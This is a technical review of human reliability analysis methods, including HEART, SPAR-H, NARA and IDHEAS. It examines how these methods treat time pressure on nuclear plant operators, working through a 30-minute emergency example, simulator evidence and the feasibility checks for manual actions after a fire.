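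HCR/ORE has the same weakness. Its formula gives the probability that a crew has not yet responded, assuming the crew will eventually reach the right diagnosis.

Wrong diagnoses can outnumber late ones. Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, applied HuREX to 105 simulator records from 12 crews and found 15 diagnostic errors. In 11 of these, the crew chose the wrong event or wrongly concluded that there were several, and in the other four it was late. An analyst who modelled only lateness would miss almost three-quarters of these errors.

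The errors also clustered in the complicated scenarios. Crews made none in the 21 records of a total loss of feedwater or of electrical power, which have fairly obvious symptoms, but three in the four records of an excessive demand for steam combined with a failed safety system. Diagnosis took longer on average too, more than 10 minutes for the excessive steam demand compared with about 5 for the loss of feedwater, so slow diagnosis and wrong diagnosis may share a cause. Jung does not treat the 15 errors as outright failures, because instructors stepped in when a crew exceeded the time limit and some of the crews might otherwise have recovered.

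Counts like these can supply the other part of the estimate, the probability of a mistake when time is adequate. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2022) estimated human error probabilities from two collections of simulator data in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*. SACADA is the NRC's database of operators' performance in simulator training, and HuREX provides the Korean records. In slides for the PSAM 18 conference, Kim, Kim and colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute describe a new method for computer-based control rooms that draws on empirical evidence for both error probabilities and performance times.

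### Simulated operators

Crews are scarce and simulator sessions are expensive, so some researchers estimate response times from the times of smaller actions. Boring and colleagues describe an early version, from the design of office software, that allows 0.2 seconds to press a key, 1.1 seconds to point a mouse and 1.35 seconds to prepare mentally for an action. For control rooms, Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory fitted a general distribution to a large set of task completion times from simulated accidents. An analyst can adjust this distribution for the conditions of a particular case.

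Adding up step times gives a reasonable typical time, but the estimated probability of a very long time can be badly wrong. Suppose a diagnosis has 12 steps, each with a median of half a minute and a sigma of 0.5. If the step times vary independently, slow and fast steps largely cancel out, and the chance of exceeding 15 minutes is less than 1 in 100,000. If a slow crew is slow at every step, the delays accumulate and the probability is 0.03.

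ADS-IDAC, a simulation of a control room crew, deals with this by giving each simulated crew a speed multiplier that applies throughout the accident. It also represents different ways of reaching a diagnosis. "Hamlet" crews keep seeking confirmation long after most would have acted, "Vagabond" crews jump from one explanation to the next, and "Garden Path" crews keep their first explanation despite contrary evidence.

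The times in ADS-IDAC still come from expert judgement. Boring and colleagues report that its developers calibrated the model against crews at Halden, partly by adding pauses for crew briefings that the written procedures did not account for. HUNTER, a newer program from Idaho National Laboratory, also simulates operators working through plant procedures, and Park, Boring and colleagues (2024) report that the project has collected simulator data to calibrate it. A calibrated model can produce thousands of runs from a few dozen observed ones, but the rare failures in those runs come from the model's assumptions and are not further observations of real crews.

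### Crews that expect trouble

All these data are also limited because operators in a simulator know something is about to go wrong, while a real crew may have had months of quiet shifts and several false alarms. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model*, a case study with timings from a full-scale simulator, found agreement with the model's basic framework. It also criticised parts of the model, based on the timings and on operators' accounts of how their behaviour differs between the simulator and the plant.

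The difference between a simulator and a real plant probably matters most in the first few minutes, when a crew has to notice a signal and believe it. If every crew in the 30-minute case spent two extra minutes doubting the alarm, each would have 13 minutes left to make the same diagnosis as in the simulator. At a sigma of 0.57, the probability of failure would rise from 0.05 to 0.09. Simulator crews also have no reason to hesitate over the cost of an unnecessary shutdown.

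Crews may not always respond faster in a simulator than in a real accident. With an instructor watching, they may read each step aloud and check it twice, which could make them slower than they would be at work. Training sessions also have time limits, and when an instructor steps in, the analyst loses the slow response times that are most needed. HCR/ORE does not adjust for any of these effects, and the NRC noted that it gives no guidance on allowing for the stress of a real accident.

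The NRC nevertheless thought analysts could reasonably use simulator results if the simulator reproduced the plant conditions well and the analysts considered what would differ in reality. This seems right for the long middle part of an emergency, when the alarm is no longer in doubt and the crew is working through procedures. Comparisons are safer still. If the same crews take twice as long with one display as with another, their alertness is unlikely to explain the difference, because it affects both times.

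Simulators are also good at exposing faults that would defeat almost any crew. Moieni and colleagues mention a plant where an error in the procedure for restoring main feedwater prevented 14 or 15 crews from restoring it. Those crews had no response times, so no value of sigma would have described them. The utility corrected the procedure and reviewed the logic behind it.

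## Does a shortage of time multiply errors by eleven, as HEART says?

Analysts can use the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) without simulator times, which they may not have for a task in a hospital or on a railway. Jerry Williams, a British human factors specialist, first proposed it in 1985. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) reports that analysts have since used it in healthcare, rail, aviation, offshore engineering and the process industries as well as in nuclear power. HEART treats a shortage of time as one of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. To account for it, the analyst multiplies the probability of error by up to 11, rather than reading the probability from a curve plotted against the minutes available.

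### From task type to probability

The analyst first chooses one of nine generic task types, each with a base probability of failure under good conditions, and then picks the error-producing conditions that apply. Every condition has a maximum effect, from 1.02 for the weakest to 17 for unfamiliarity with the task. The analyst judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, what proportion of that maximum is present. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, give the formula for each condition:

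effect = (maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1

HEART calculates the probability of failure by multiplying the base probability by the effect of each condition that makes errors more likely. If a shortage of time is judged to apply at half its full strength, its effect is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6.

In the 30-minute case, the crew is working through an emergency procedure. One suitable task type is restoring or shifting a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking. Its base probability is 0.003, which becomes 0.018 at half proportion. But diagnosis could also count as a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill, which has a base probability of 0.16 and becomes 0.96 at the same proportion. In a modern control room, an analyst might even choose the type for responding to a system command with the help of an automated system that correctly interprets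 the plant's state.

| Task type | Base probability | Proportion 0.1 | Proportion 0.5 | Proportion 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a command with automated help | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.00012 | 0.00022 |
| Following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.033 |
| Complex task needing comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 1.76 |

The time factor can multiply HEART's error probability by at most 11, while classifying the task as complex rather than procedural multiplies it by 53. THERP's median for the same crew was 0.03. HEART gives roughly the same figure if the analyst reads a one-line description of the task as procedural, but predicts almost certain failure if the analyst reads it as complex.

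The last figure in the table is above one, so it cannot be a probability. A developer of HEART told Baweja and colleagues that a result above one generally indicates a serious problem, and that precise numbers matter less than finding the most influential factors. This is a fair defence of HEART as a design tool, and much of its original purpose was to reduce errors, but it is less helpful to someone who has to put a number into a risk assessment.

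The analyst also has to decide how to turn minutes into a proportion. The full name of the condition is a shortage of time available for error detection and correction, which is narrower than a shortage of time in general. The median crew in the 30-minute case finishes its diagnosis at minute 11 and could still revise it until minute 20. One analyst could reasonably decide that nine minutes is enough to correct a mistake, and so leave the base probability at 0.003. Another, thinking of the slower crews, could choose a proportion of one half or more.

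Because the proportion stops at 1, HEART cannot represent a task that has become impossible. If the damage came at minute 14, every crew would fail, because execution alone would last until minute 15, but HEART would still give 0.033 for the procedural task with the full time factor. An analyst who uses HEART for an action with a deadline therefore has to estimate separately how many crews would be late. The effect also never falls below 1, so an extra hour cannot bring the probability below 0.003.

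### Counting haste twice

Some of the task types already include speed. Fairly simple tasks performed rapidly or with scant attention have a base error probability of 0.09, and routine, highly practised, rapid tasks have one of 0.02. The least reliable type, a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed, has a base error probability of 0.55.

An analyst might put a crew in the first of these types because it is in a hurry, and then add the time condition at half proportion for the same reason, which raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.54. If the 0.09 already applies to people working fast, much of that increase comes from counting the same haste twice.

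An analyst can also make the opposite mistake, by applying a shortage of time to a task type that assumes there is enough. The type for completely familiar, highly practised work has a base error probability of 0.0004, and its description includes time to correct a potential error. If time is short, the task doesn't fit that description, so the analyst should probably choose a different type.

### What supports the figure of 11

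HEART's error-producing conditions came from a review of published experiments. In an interview with Baweja and colleagues, its developer described reading work on response time, learning and memory from the viewpoint of human error, and finding factors that recurred across experiments.

Thirty years later, Bell and Williams checked HEART's conditions against newer research. They screened about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources. A study qualified if it had at least ten people in each experimental condition, participants representative of the working population, and usable error counts. They excluded reaction times because converting those into error rates requires assumptions about cause and effect. This left 180 papers, or about five for each HEART condition. Bell and Williams then looked at how the data clustered and estimated the worst case, using expert judgement to deal with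 outliers.

Bell and Williams kept 32 of the 38 conditions at their original values, including the shortage of time. They write that research indicates time pressure makes errors about 11 times as likely, compared with about 1.4 times for boredom. They do not name the studies behind the 11 in this paper, but refer readers to a longer review. In *Evaluation and Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2018), they again conclude that the method needs only minor adjustments.

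A condition could keep its multiplier either because new evidence supported it or because no new information challenged it. For example, a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives kept its multiplier although, by Bell and Williams's own account, nobody had studied it systematically. The 2016 paper does not specify which reason applies to time pressure, so the unchanged multiplier is weak evidence for the factor of eleven.

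A multiplier can be based on very little data, as the ones Bell and Williams revised show. For unnecessary team members, they had two original studies and found one new one, in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test when another person was present. They raised the multiplier from 1.03 to 1.2. For high emotional stress, they found only a few quantitative studies, with effects between 1.02 and 2.2, and raised the multiplier from 1.3 to 2. Bell and Williams accept doubts about the size of the effects, but not about their existence or relative importance.

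### Speed and accuracy in experiments

People who answer faster usually take in less evidence and make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The size of the effect depends on how much time they lose. As an invented example, suppose that someone choosing between two answers is wrong half the time with no time to think and 1 percent of the time with no deadline, and that the error probability after t seconds is

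P = 0.01 + 0.49 × exp(−t).

Cutting the time from 6 seconds to 4 makes errors 1.7 times as likely, cutting it to 2 makes them about 7 times as likely, and cutting it to 1 about 17 times. An experimenter could therefore obtain a multiplier of 11, or almost any other, by choosing the deadline. A maximum effect means little without knowing how severe the shortage was.

The NRC has collected many real comparisons for its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA. In a draft of the collection, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, summarise how much time pressure and stress together change error rates. The final version, the NRC's *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), followed in January 2025. These are the ranges in the draft:

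| Type of activity | Error rate compared with normal conditions |
|---|---|
| Detecting information | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Understanding a situation | 1.5 to 7 times |
| Making a decision | 1.5 to 7 times |
| Carrying out an action | Often unchanged, and sometimes 10 to 20 percent lower under time pressure |

All of these ranges are below 11. A meta-analysis by Szalma and colleagues, which Xing and colleagues include, suggests the same order. Across 125 studies, time pressure reduced accuracy by 0.66 standard deviations in tasks that required thinking and by 0.33 in tasks of perception, and it barely affected motor tasks. A crew in a hurry is more likely to misjudge what is wrong than to turn a familiar switch the wrong way. These effect sizes are not multipliers, but they also suggest that a single factor for every kind of task is too crude.

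An experiment by Leon and Revelle (1985) gives a rough idea of how much time pressure increases errors. They had 120 students solve geometric analogies, either relaxed and without a time limit or under pressure. Those under pressure were told that each problem would soon vanish from the screen and would count as an error if unsolved. Only a fifth of the problems did vanish, after a time that Xing and colleagues describe as adequate. Errors rose from 1.2 to 4.6 percent on the simplest problems, a factor of 3.8, and from 8.3 to 37.5 percent on the hardest, a factor of 4.5. Both factors include the effect of a threat to the students' self-esteem as well as the time limit.

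Other effects in the collection are smaller. Senior medical residents who were told they were behind schedule misdiagnosed 67 percent of written cases, compared with 49 percent without the message. When students had 2 seconds instead of 10 to compare passport photographs, they missed 42 percent of mismatched faces instead of 30 percent, and their errors on matching faces hardly changed.

These small factors do not rule out a larger one, because an error rate that starts high cannot rise many times over. The residents' error rate could have doubled at most, even if the pressure had made every diagnosis wrong. By contrast, the error rate on Leon and Revelle's simplest problems could have risen about eightyfold, but it rose less than fourfold.

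Defenders of the 11 can also point out that it is meant as a worst case. Experimenters cannot expose people to real danger, and a message about falling behind schedule is mild compared with a reactor that will overheat in a quarter of an hour. But most of the people in such experiments are not trained operators. Gideon and Boring (2024), in *Experience-Performance Impact Curve (EPIC)*, argue that experience significantly changes the effect of time pressure on decisions and that traditional methods often neglect this. Simulator records from nuclear plants cannot yet settle the matter because, according to Xing and colleagues, neither SACADA nor HuREX, the American and Korean databases, collects data on time pressure and stress.

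Researchers have better evidence for how haste causes errors than for how many it causes. In the studies that Xing and colleagues reviewed, people under stress made more bad decisions because they stopped gathering information too early and considered fewer alternatives. *Participants' speed-accuracy trade-off behavior in high-stress situations in simulator studies* describes the same pattern in two simulators. In one, the car prompted participants to take over driving, and in the other, participants did a search task in virtual reality. Some reacted quickly, ignored obvious visual cues and failed a task they could have completed.

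An elevenfold increase is therefore plausible for a difficult judgement with a severe loss of thinking time, but it is too high for a typical case and for most physical actions. Replacing 11 with 7, the top of the range in the draft, would reduce the effect at half proportion from 6 to 4 and the procedural estimate for the 30-minute case from 0.018 to 0.012, but the choice of task type makes a much larger difference.

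The ranking of the conditions may matter more. Bell and Williams proposed a new condition for distraction and interruption with a maximum effect of 4, far below the 11 for time. In IDHEAS-DATA, interruptions raise error rates by a factor of 2 to 10 and doing several tasks at once raises them by a factor of 10 to 40. Both upper limits are higher than the 7 for time pressure. A crew short of time in an emergency is often dealing with several alarms at once. If an accident record or a realistic exercise shows an elevenfold increase in errors, some of the increase could come from the extra tasks.

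### Multiplying one condition by another

HEART multiplies the effects of its conditions as though they were independent. Leon and Revelle also measured their students' anxiety, so their results on the hardest problems offer a small test of this rule.

| Students | Errors | Compared with first row |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed setting, less anxious | 6.1% | 1 |
| Relaxed setting, more anxious | 13.3% | 2.2 |
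| Time pressure, less anxious | 35.2% | 5.8 |
| Time pressure, more anxious | 38.6% | 6.3 |

Multiplying 2.2 by 5.8 predicts an error rate of about 77 percent for the last group, twice the observed rate. Adding the two increases to the base rate predicts about 42 percent, which is much closer. Bell and Williams cite this experiment for an anxiety effect of 2.2, which matches the effect in the relaxed setting, but under time pressure the effect was only 1.1.

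The wider literature mostly agrees. Xing and colleagues found that multiplication tends to overestimate combined effects. They cite Liu and Liu's analysis of 31 papers, in which the multiplied effects were typically larger than the observed ones, but the sums did not differ significantly from them. The combined effect can still exceed the sum, for example when two tasks both draw on working memory and the first nearly fills it.

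HEART's developer told Baweja and colleagues that there is no consistent evidence that factors combine to have more than the sum of their separate effects. HEART nevertheless multiplies them, which he justified as simple and intuitive. Asked the same question, a developer of NARA, HEART's successor for nuclear plants, said that some data did show more than additive effects and that multiplication gives conservative numbers.

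That conservatism can be large. If the crew in the 30-minute case faced both a full shortage of time and a completely unfamiliar situation, HEART would multiply the base probability by 11 × 17 = 187, giving 0.56 for the procedural task. Adding the two increases instead (1 + 10 + 16) gives a factor of 27 and a probability of 0.08. An analyst who lists several overlapping conditions, such as time pressure, stress and overload, can therefore calculate that failure is nearly certain even if no single judgement is extreme.

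### HEART's descendants

NARA (Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment) keeps HEART's formula but uses more recent data and task types that suit a nuclear plant. Its developers reduced HEART's 38 conditions to 18 by looking at existing plant risk assessments. About 30 British assessors agreed that the discarded conditions were only of academic interest. The developer interviewed by Baweja and colleagues named time pressure, unfamiliarity and a misleading interface as the three big factors.

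Two other methods adapt HEART to transport. Kirwan and Gibson's *CARA* (2007) sets out the technical basis for an air traffic control version. Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board proposed a railway version, RARA, in 2012. Ciani et al., in *Improving Human Reliability Analysis for Railway Systems Using Fuzzy Logic*, call RARA the only widely recognised approach in that field.

HEART's descendants, such as NARA, CARA and RARA, can give an analyst a better choice of tasks, which matters more than the exact time factor. They are weaker as evidence for the multiplier of 11, because a similar figure in one of them would support Williams's only if it came from new counts of errors rather than from HEART.

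NARA's developers also spent a couple of years trying to include favourable conditions, such as a good crew or ample time, that would lower the probability of error, but they found no consistent effect. They nicknamed it the John Wayne effect and decided that a risk assessment could not count on it, because John Wayne might not be on shift that day.

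## How does SPAR-H score the time available?

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a simplified method that researchers in Idaho developed for the NRC. It lowers the probability of a failed diagnosis by a factor of up to 100 when a crew has plenty of time, whereas NARA's developers decided not to lower error probabilities for that reason. The first version of SPAR-H appeared in 1995, and the NRC published the current one in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman and colleagues, 2005).

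The analyst starts with a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting contradictory readings to simply deciding to act. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button. Most human failure events involve both, so the analyst calculates a probability for each and adds them. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (2011), written for the NRC, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues expect an analyst who leaves out either part to justify it.

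The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the control interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. A factor that makes no important difference stays at its nominal level, with a multiplier of 1. Multiplying the base probability by all eight multipliers gives the estimate. If M is the product of the multipliers,

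P = base × M.

When three or more factors are negative, the 2005 method uses a corrected formula, because the simple product can easily exceed 1:

P = (base × M) / (base × (M − 1) + 1)

The correction multiplies the odds of failure by M instead of the probability. Odds can grow without limit, but the probability stays below 1.

Under the rule about three factors, adding a negative factor can lower the calculated probability of error. Barely adequate time and a poor interface each multiply the probability of a failed diagnosis by 10, giving 0.01 × 100 = 1. High stress doubles M to 200, but it is also the third negative factor, so the correction applies and the probability falls to 0.67. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its own analysts, avoids this by applying the correction whenever the result approaches or exceeds 1, regardless of how many factors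 are negative.

### The levels of available time

These are the levels on the worksheets for a plant at power:

| Level | Time available for diagnosis | Time available for action | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Too little to diagnose the problem | Too little to carry out the action | None: failure is certain |
| Barely adequate | About two-thirds of nominal time | About the time required | 10 |
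| Nominal | Enough on average | Somewhat more than the time required | 1 |
| Extra | One to two times nominal, and over 30 minutes | At least 5 times the time required | 0.1 |
| Expansive | More than twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | At least 50 times the time required | 0.01 |

Unlike HEART, SPAR-H can therefore represent a task that has become impossible. But the analyst has to judge the nominal time before choosing a level. Whaley and colleagues advise imagining an average operator who decides systematically and thoughtfully, and including the time to collect readings, talk to colleagues and get permission.

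Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, object that the method offers very little help with this estimate, which an inexperienced analyst could find difficult. They want guidance on how distractions, reading the procedures and the crew's working style affect the time a task takes.

Whaley and colleagues also restate the levels as time margins. Time is barely adequate when the margin is zero, nominal when it is small, extra when it is positive but less than the time required, and expansive when it exceeds the time required. These definitions are easier to picture, but they don't clearly separate nominal from extra, because a small margin is also positive and less than the time required.

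### Choosing a level in the 30-minute case

Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to set aside enough time for the action first and give the remainder to diagnosis. In the 30-minute case, execution takes 10 minutes and receives the nominal probability of 0.001, which leaves 15 minutes for a diagnosis with a median of 6. An analyst could score those 15 minutes in several ways:

| Reasoning | Level | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and action |
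|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes is more than enough on average, but below the 30-minute minimum for extra time | Nominal | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| A careful diagnosis would take about 15 minutes, so there is no margin | Barely adequate | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| The margin of 9 minutes exceeds the 6 minutes required | Expansive | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

The nominal level fits the 2005 definitions best. An analyst without simulator times could still choose "barely adequate", for example if operators said they would want a supervisor's agreement before acting. Whaley and colleagues allow only these two levels, whose multipliers differ by a factor of ten, when the analyst has not estimated the time required for diagnosis. The time margins alone would give the expansive level. Whaley and colleagues would presumably reject it here because they keep the 30-minute minimum, although they suggest that thinking in margins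 might lead analysts to apply that minimum less literally.

The minimum itself creates a large jump in the estimated probability. If the damage came at minute 44 instead of minute 30, the crew would have 29 minutes for diagnosis, and the probability of a failed diagnosis would still be 0.01. If it came at minute 46, the crew would have 31 minutes, which is more than twice the median and just over the minimum, so the level would change from nominal to expansive and the probability would drop to 0.0001. The two extra minutes would reduce the total probability, including the action, tenfold. On the lognormal curve with a sigma of 0.5, the same two minutes reduce the probability only from about 0.0008 to 0.0005.

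An analyst could reasonably refuse to call 31 minutes expansive, because the 2005 description of that level also mentions a day or more, but this means ignoring the numerical part of the definition. Whaley and colleagues warn against precise time estimates that move a result from one level to another, and they accept that analysts cannot sharply separate nominal, extra and expansive time. When an estimate is close to the border between two levels, the analyst can at least report the result for both.

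### Where the multipliers came from

The 2005 documentation did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) traced most of them to THERP. Blackman had helped develop SPAR-H. The base probability for action comes from the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for operating a switch by mistake, and from similar entries in THERP. The base probability for diagnosis is THERP's median for a diagnosis within 30 minutes. Boring and Blackman connect it with a general plant design rule that operators should have half an hour before they must act, rather than with a measurement of how often people fail.

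The time levels for diagnosis match five points on THERP's screening curve:

| SPAR-H level | SPAR-H diagnosis probability | Matching time in THERP | THERP screening median | THERP nominal median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 1 | 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| Barely adequate | 0.1 | 20 minutes | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Nominal | 0.01 | 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Extra | 0.001 | 1 hour | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
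| Expansive | 0.0001 | 1 day | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Agreement between SPAR-H and THERP is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because both depend on the same specialists' consensus about how quickly the probability of a failed diagnosis should fall. SPAR-H also uses the deliberately pessimistic curve, so after the first minute its values are ten times those that THERP recommends for detailed study. Treating the 0.01 as a mean removes some of this caution, because it is a median in THERP, and with the handbook's error factor of 10 the corresponding mean is 0.027.

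SPAR-H's developers borrowed these points from THERP but changed their meaning. In THERP, 0.1 is the probability of a failed diagnosis after 20 minutes. In SPAR-H, it applies to any diagnosis for which time is barely adequate, whether that is 3 minutes or 3 hours. This answers the complaint that THERP doesn't account for difficulty, since a harder problem has a longer nominal time. But the specialists who drew THERP's curve were judging elapsed minutes, so their agreement doesn't extend to a ratio of time available to time required. The crew's 15 minutes in the 30-minute case count as nominal time in SPAR-H, but THERP's screening curve gives a failure probability of 0.22, which is higher than SPAR-H's 0.1 for barely adequate time.

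The action multipliers are the same as those for diagnosis, and Boring and Blackman list no separate THERP values for them. The 1995 version gave a crew no credit for having more than 30 minutes. The 1999 revision added the lower multipliers for ample time. Boring and Blackman write that the factors may not multiply or act independently, and that the method does not guarantee valid probabilities.

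### When time is enough only on average

Nominal time is a low standard because it only has to be enough for the average crew. If the time available equals the median time required, half of all crews finish too late, but SPAR-H gives a failure probability of 0.01. At two-thirds of the median, with a sigma of 0.5, about 79 percent finish too late, but SPAR-H gives 0.1.

With the same sigma in the 30-minute case, one crew in ten would be late if the time for diagnosis were about 11 minutes, and one in a hundred if it were about 19. SPAR-H's 0.1 and 0.01 are therefore reasonable estimates of the probability of being late only when the crew has roughly two and three times the median time, respectively. An analyst who applies the labels as written could understate the probability of running out of time by a factor of 50.

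SPAR-H's defenders can answer that operators can decide very quickly when necessary, as Whaley and colleagues presume. A nominal time based on careful deliberation probably does contain some slack. This argument is good if the time required came from interviews about how a diagnosis ought to proceed, but less convincing if the time came from simulator runs, because those crews were already responding to an emergency. An analyst who has response times can avoid the problem by calculating the share of late crews directly and using SPAR-H only for errors that crews make when they have enough time.

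### Counting the clock as stress

Suppose an analyst decides that time is barely adequate in the 30-minute case, that the crew is under high stress, and that the problem is moderately complex. The multipliers are 10, 2 and 2, so M is 40. Multiplying the nominal error probability of 0.01 by 40 gives 0.40, and the correction for three negative factors reduces this to 0.4 / 1.39, or about 0.29. The action adds very little to the total. If the analyst had rated all three factors nominal, the result would have been 0.01.

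Much of that difference could come from counting one shortage of time more than once. The crew may be stressed because it has so little time, and time may be short because the problem is complex. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to find the main cause of difficulty and to give a second factor a negative rating only if it is a separate cause. If the stress comes entirely from the lack of time, the analyst should drop it, which gives an error probability of 0.2. If complexity also matters only because it makes the diagnosis take longer, the probability is 0.1. If complexity is the main problem and the crew has enough time, it is 0.02.

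The overlap goes back to 1995, when time, stress and complexity formed a single factor. Under high threat and stress, its multiplier was 5 with adequate time and 2 with expansive time. The 1999 revision split this factor into three, and the 2 and the 5 now appear under both stress and complexity. High stress with moderate complexity therefore multiplies the error probability by 4, where the old combined factor allowed 2. Boring and Blackman trace the stress multipliers to THERP's adjustments for skilled staff, and the complexity multipliers to its error rates for crews facing four or six alarms at once. Even so, several alarms at once are a common cause of stress for a crew.

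Laumann and Rasmussen found the SPAR-H guidelines inconsistent about where to count time pressure. The 2005 definition of stress includes it, while another guideline allows analysts to count a feeling of hurry under available time. They cite a study by Boring in which analysts' ratings of time and stress had a correlation of 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. The overlapping definitions could explain this, but short deadlines could also frighten people in real accidents, so we can't tell from the correlations alone how often analysts count time pressure twice.

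In 2011, Whaley and colleagues settled the definition by counting perceived time pressure as stress, whatever the actual time available. In a 2012 conference paper, also titled *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues added that analysts who have already counted a time constraint should minimise its effect on the stress rating. This helps, but two careful analysts could still disagree about whether a crew's stress comes from the deadline or from the danger.

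### Changes for the petroleum industry

Laumann and Rasmussen were working on a version of SPAR-H for the petroleum industry, known as Petro-HRA. They interviewed consultants who had used SPAR-H there, read some of the resulting analyses, and in 2014 proposed several changes to the time factor as a basis for discussion:

| Proposed level | Proposed multiplier |
|---|---|
| Not enough time | None: failure is certain |
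| Extreme time pressure, with barely enough time | 50 |
| High or moderate time pressure | 10 |
| Nominal time | 1 |
| Extra time | 0.1 |

The new multiplier of 50 fills a gap in the values SPAR-H borrowed from THERP. THERP's screening curve gives an error probability of 0.5 at 10 minutes, but SPAR-H's developers skipped from the 1-minute point to the 20-minute point, and Boring and Blackman do not explain why. Laumann and Rasmussen argue that "barely adequate" sounds more like the 10-minute point. They also cite Reer and Sträter's comparison of time curves, in which every method gave a probability of 0.5 at some point in the first minutes, though the times differed.

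The change would raise the "barely adequate" estimate for diagnosis in the 30-minute case from 0.1 to 0.5. That is closer to the distribution of response times, since about half of all crews are late when the time available equals the median time required. The choice of label would also matter more, because changing it from "nominal" to "barely adequate" would multiply the estimate by 50. Laumann and Rasmussen acknowledge that each level still needs a definition in minutes.

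They would remove the multiplier of 0.01 for expansive time because they consider it very optimistic. The NRC's handbook gives some support for this, as it recommends a minimum probability of 1 in 100,000 for a single human failure event and points out that the operators at Three Mile Island had many hours but still made mistakes. The 0.01 often matters less than it appears to. When an event includes an action with nominal time, the action alone contributes 0.001, so replacing 0.01 with 0.1 for the diagnosis raises the total only from 0.0011 to 0.002.

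Laumann and Rasmussen would also move time pressure out of stress and into available time. Stress would cover only "threat stress", such as fear of injury or of losing one's professional standing. This would remove the main way analysts could count time pressure twice. But the available-time factor would then combine the risk of finishing late with the risk of making a mistake in a hurry, and the analyst could not tell from the result which one to reduce.

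### SPAR-H at the NRC today

In its December 2025 handbook, the NRC still allows analysts to use SPAR-H when they assess operating events, though they may instead use IDHEAS-ECA, the newer method that calculates the probability of running out of time separately. The NRC has also published examples in which analysts applied IDHEAS-ECA to human failure events from its standard plant models.

Those plant models are called SPAR models, and they display their human error probabilities in the SPAR-H format. The NRC explains that the values are industry averages and were not derived with SPAR-H. There is therefore no earlier SPAR-H calculation for an analyst to confirm, and an analyst who gets a different value with SPAR-H has not necessarily made a mistake.

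## How do analysts decide whether an action fits in the time available?

HEART and SPAR-H treat a shortage of time as a multiplier on the probability of error. An analyst with estimates of the time available and the time required can compare them directly. Before making the comparison, the analyst checks that the action is possible, because a crew with plenty of time will still fail if the valve it needs has jammed.

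### Feasibility before probability

Fires are a good test of this check because a fire can take away almost anything an operator needs. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged the cables of redundant safety equipment. The NRC then required plants to separate such cables, either by fire barriers or by distance combined with detectors and automatic suppression. Some plants did not meet this requirement everywhere. In place of the missing protection, they relied on operators to work valves and breakers by hand, without the NRC's approval.

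The NRC (2005) proposed a rule with acceptance criteria for these actions, but later dropped it because it would not have greatly reduced the number of exemption requests. The agency kept the criteria in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), a guide for its reviewers. An action is feasible if people can complete it within the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so dependably under varying conditions. For example, one success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

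For control room crews, Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)*, list seven conditions:

- enough time to complete the tasks
- enough people
- cues that prompt the action
- procedures and training
- a location that people can reach
- the equipment needed for the tasks
- plant components that still work

If any of these is missing, the action gets no credit, and analysts treat failure as certain in the risk assessment. In a fire, the missing condition may be something other than time. A short circuit in a burning cable can drive a motorised valve so hard that nobody can then turn it by hand. The NRC also tells reviewers not to count members of the fire brigade among the people available, and generally to give no credit if smoke could seriously affect visibility. If the only operator free to walk to the equipment in the 30-minute case belongs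 to the fire brigade, the action gets no credit, even though the crew appears to have 9 minutes to spare.

Plants document these checks in some detail. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, includes photographs of the equipment operators would handle, plan views of the fire areas and an estimate of how quickly smoke detectors respond.

The 2007 guide does not cover crews that abandon the control room because of a fire. Abandonment is harder to assess because the fires that could force a crew out vary widely and success depends on a whole set of actions. Analysts could start with the guide's timelines for linked actions. If one operator must finish at one panel before walking to the next, they add the times together. If two operators work in parallel, the total is the slower operator's time, unless one has to wait for the other.

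### Finding the two times

To estimate the time available, analysts usually simulate how heat and water move through the plant if nobody intervenes, and note when a temperature, pressure or water level crosses its safety limit. Sometimes a simpler calculation is enough, such as dividing the water in a tank by the rate at which the pumps draw it out. Simulations take a lot of work to set up and run, so analysts can rarely do several. The NRC suggests repeated runs mainly for actions that strongly affect the plant's overall risk.

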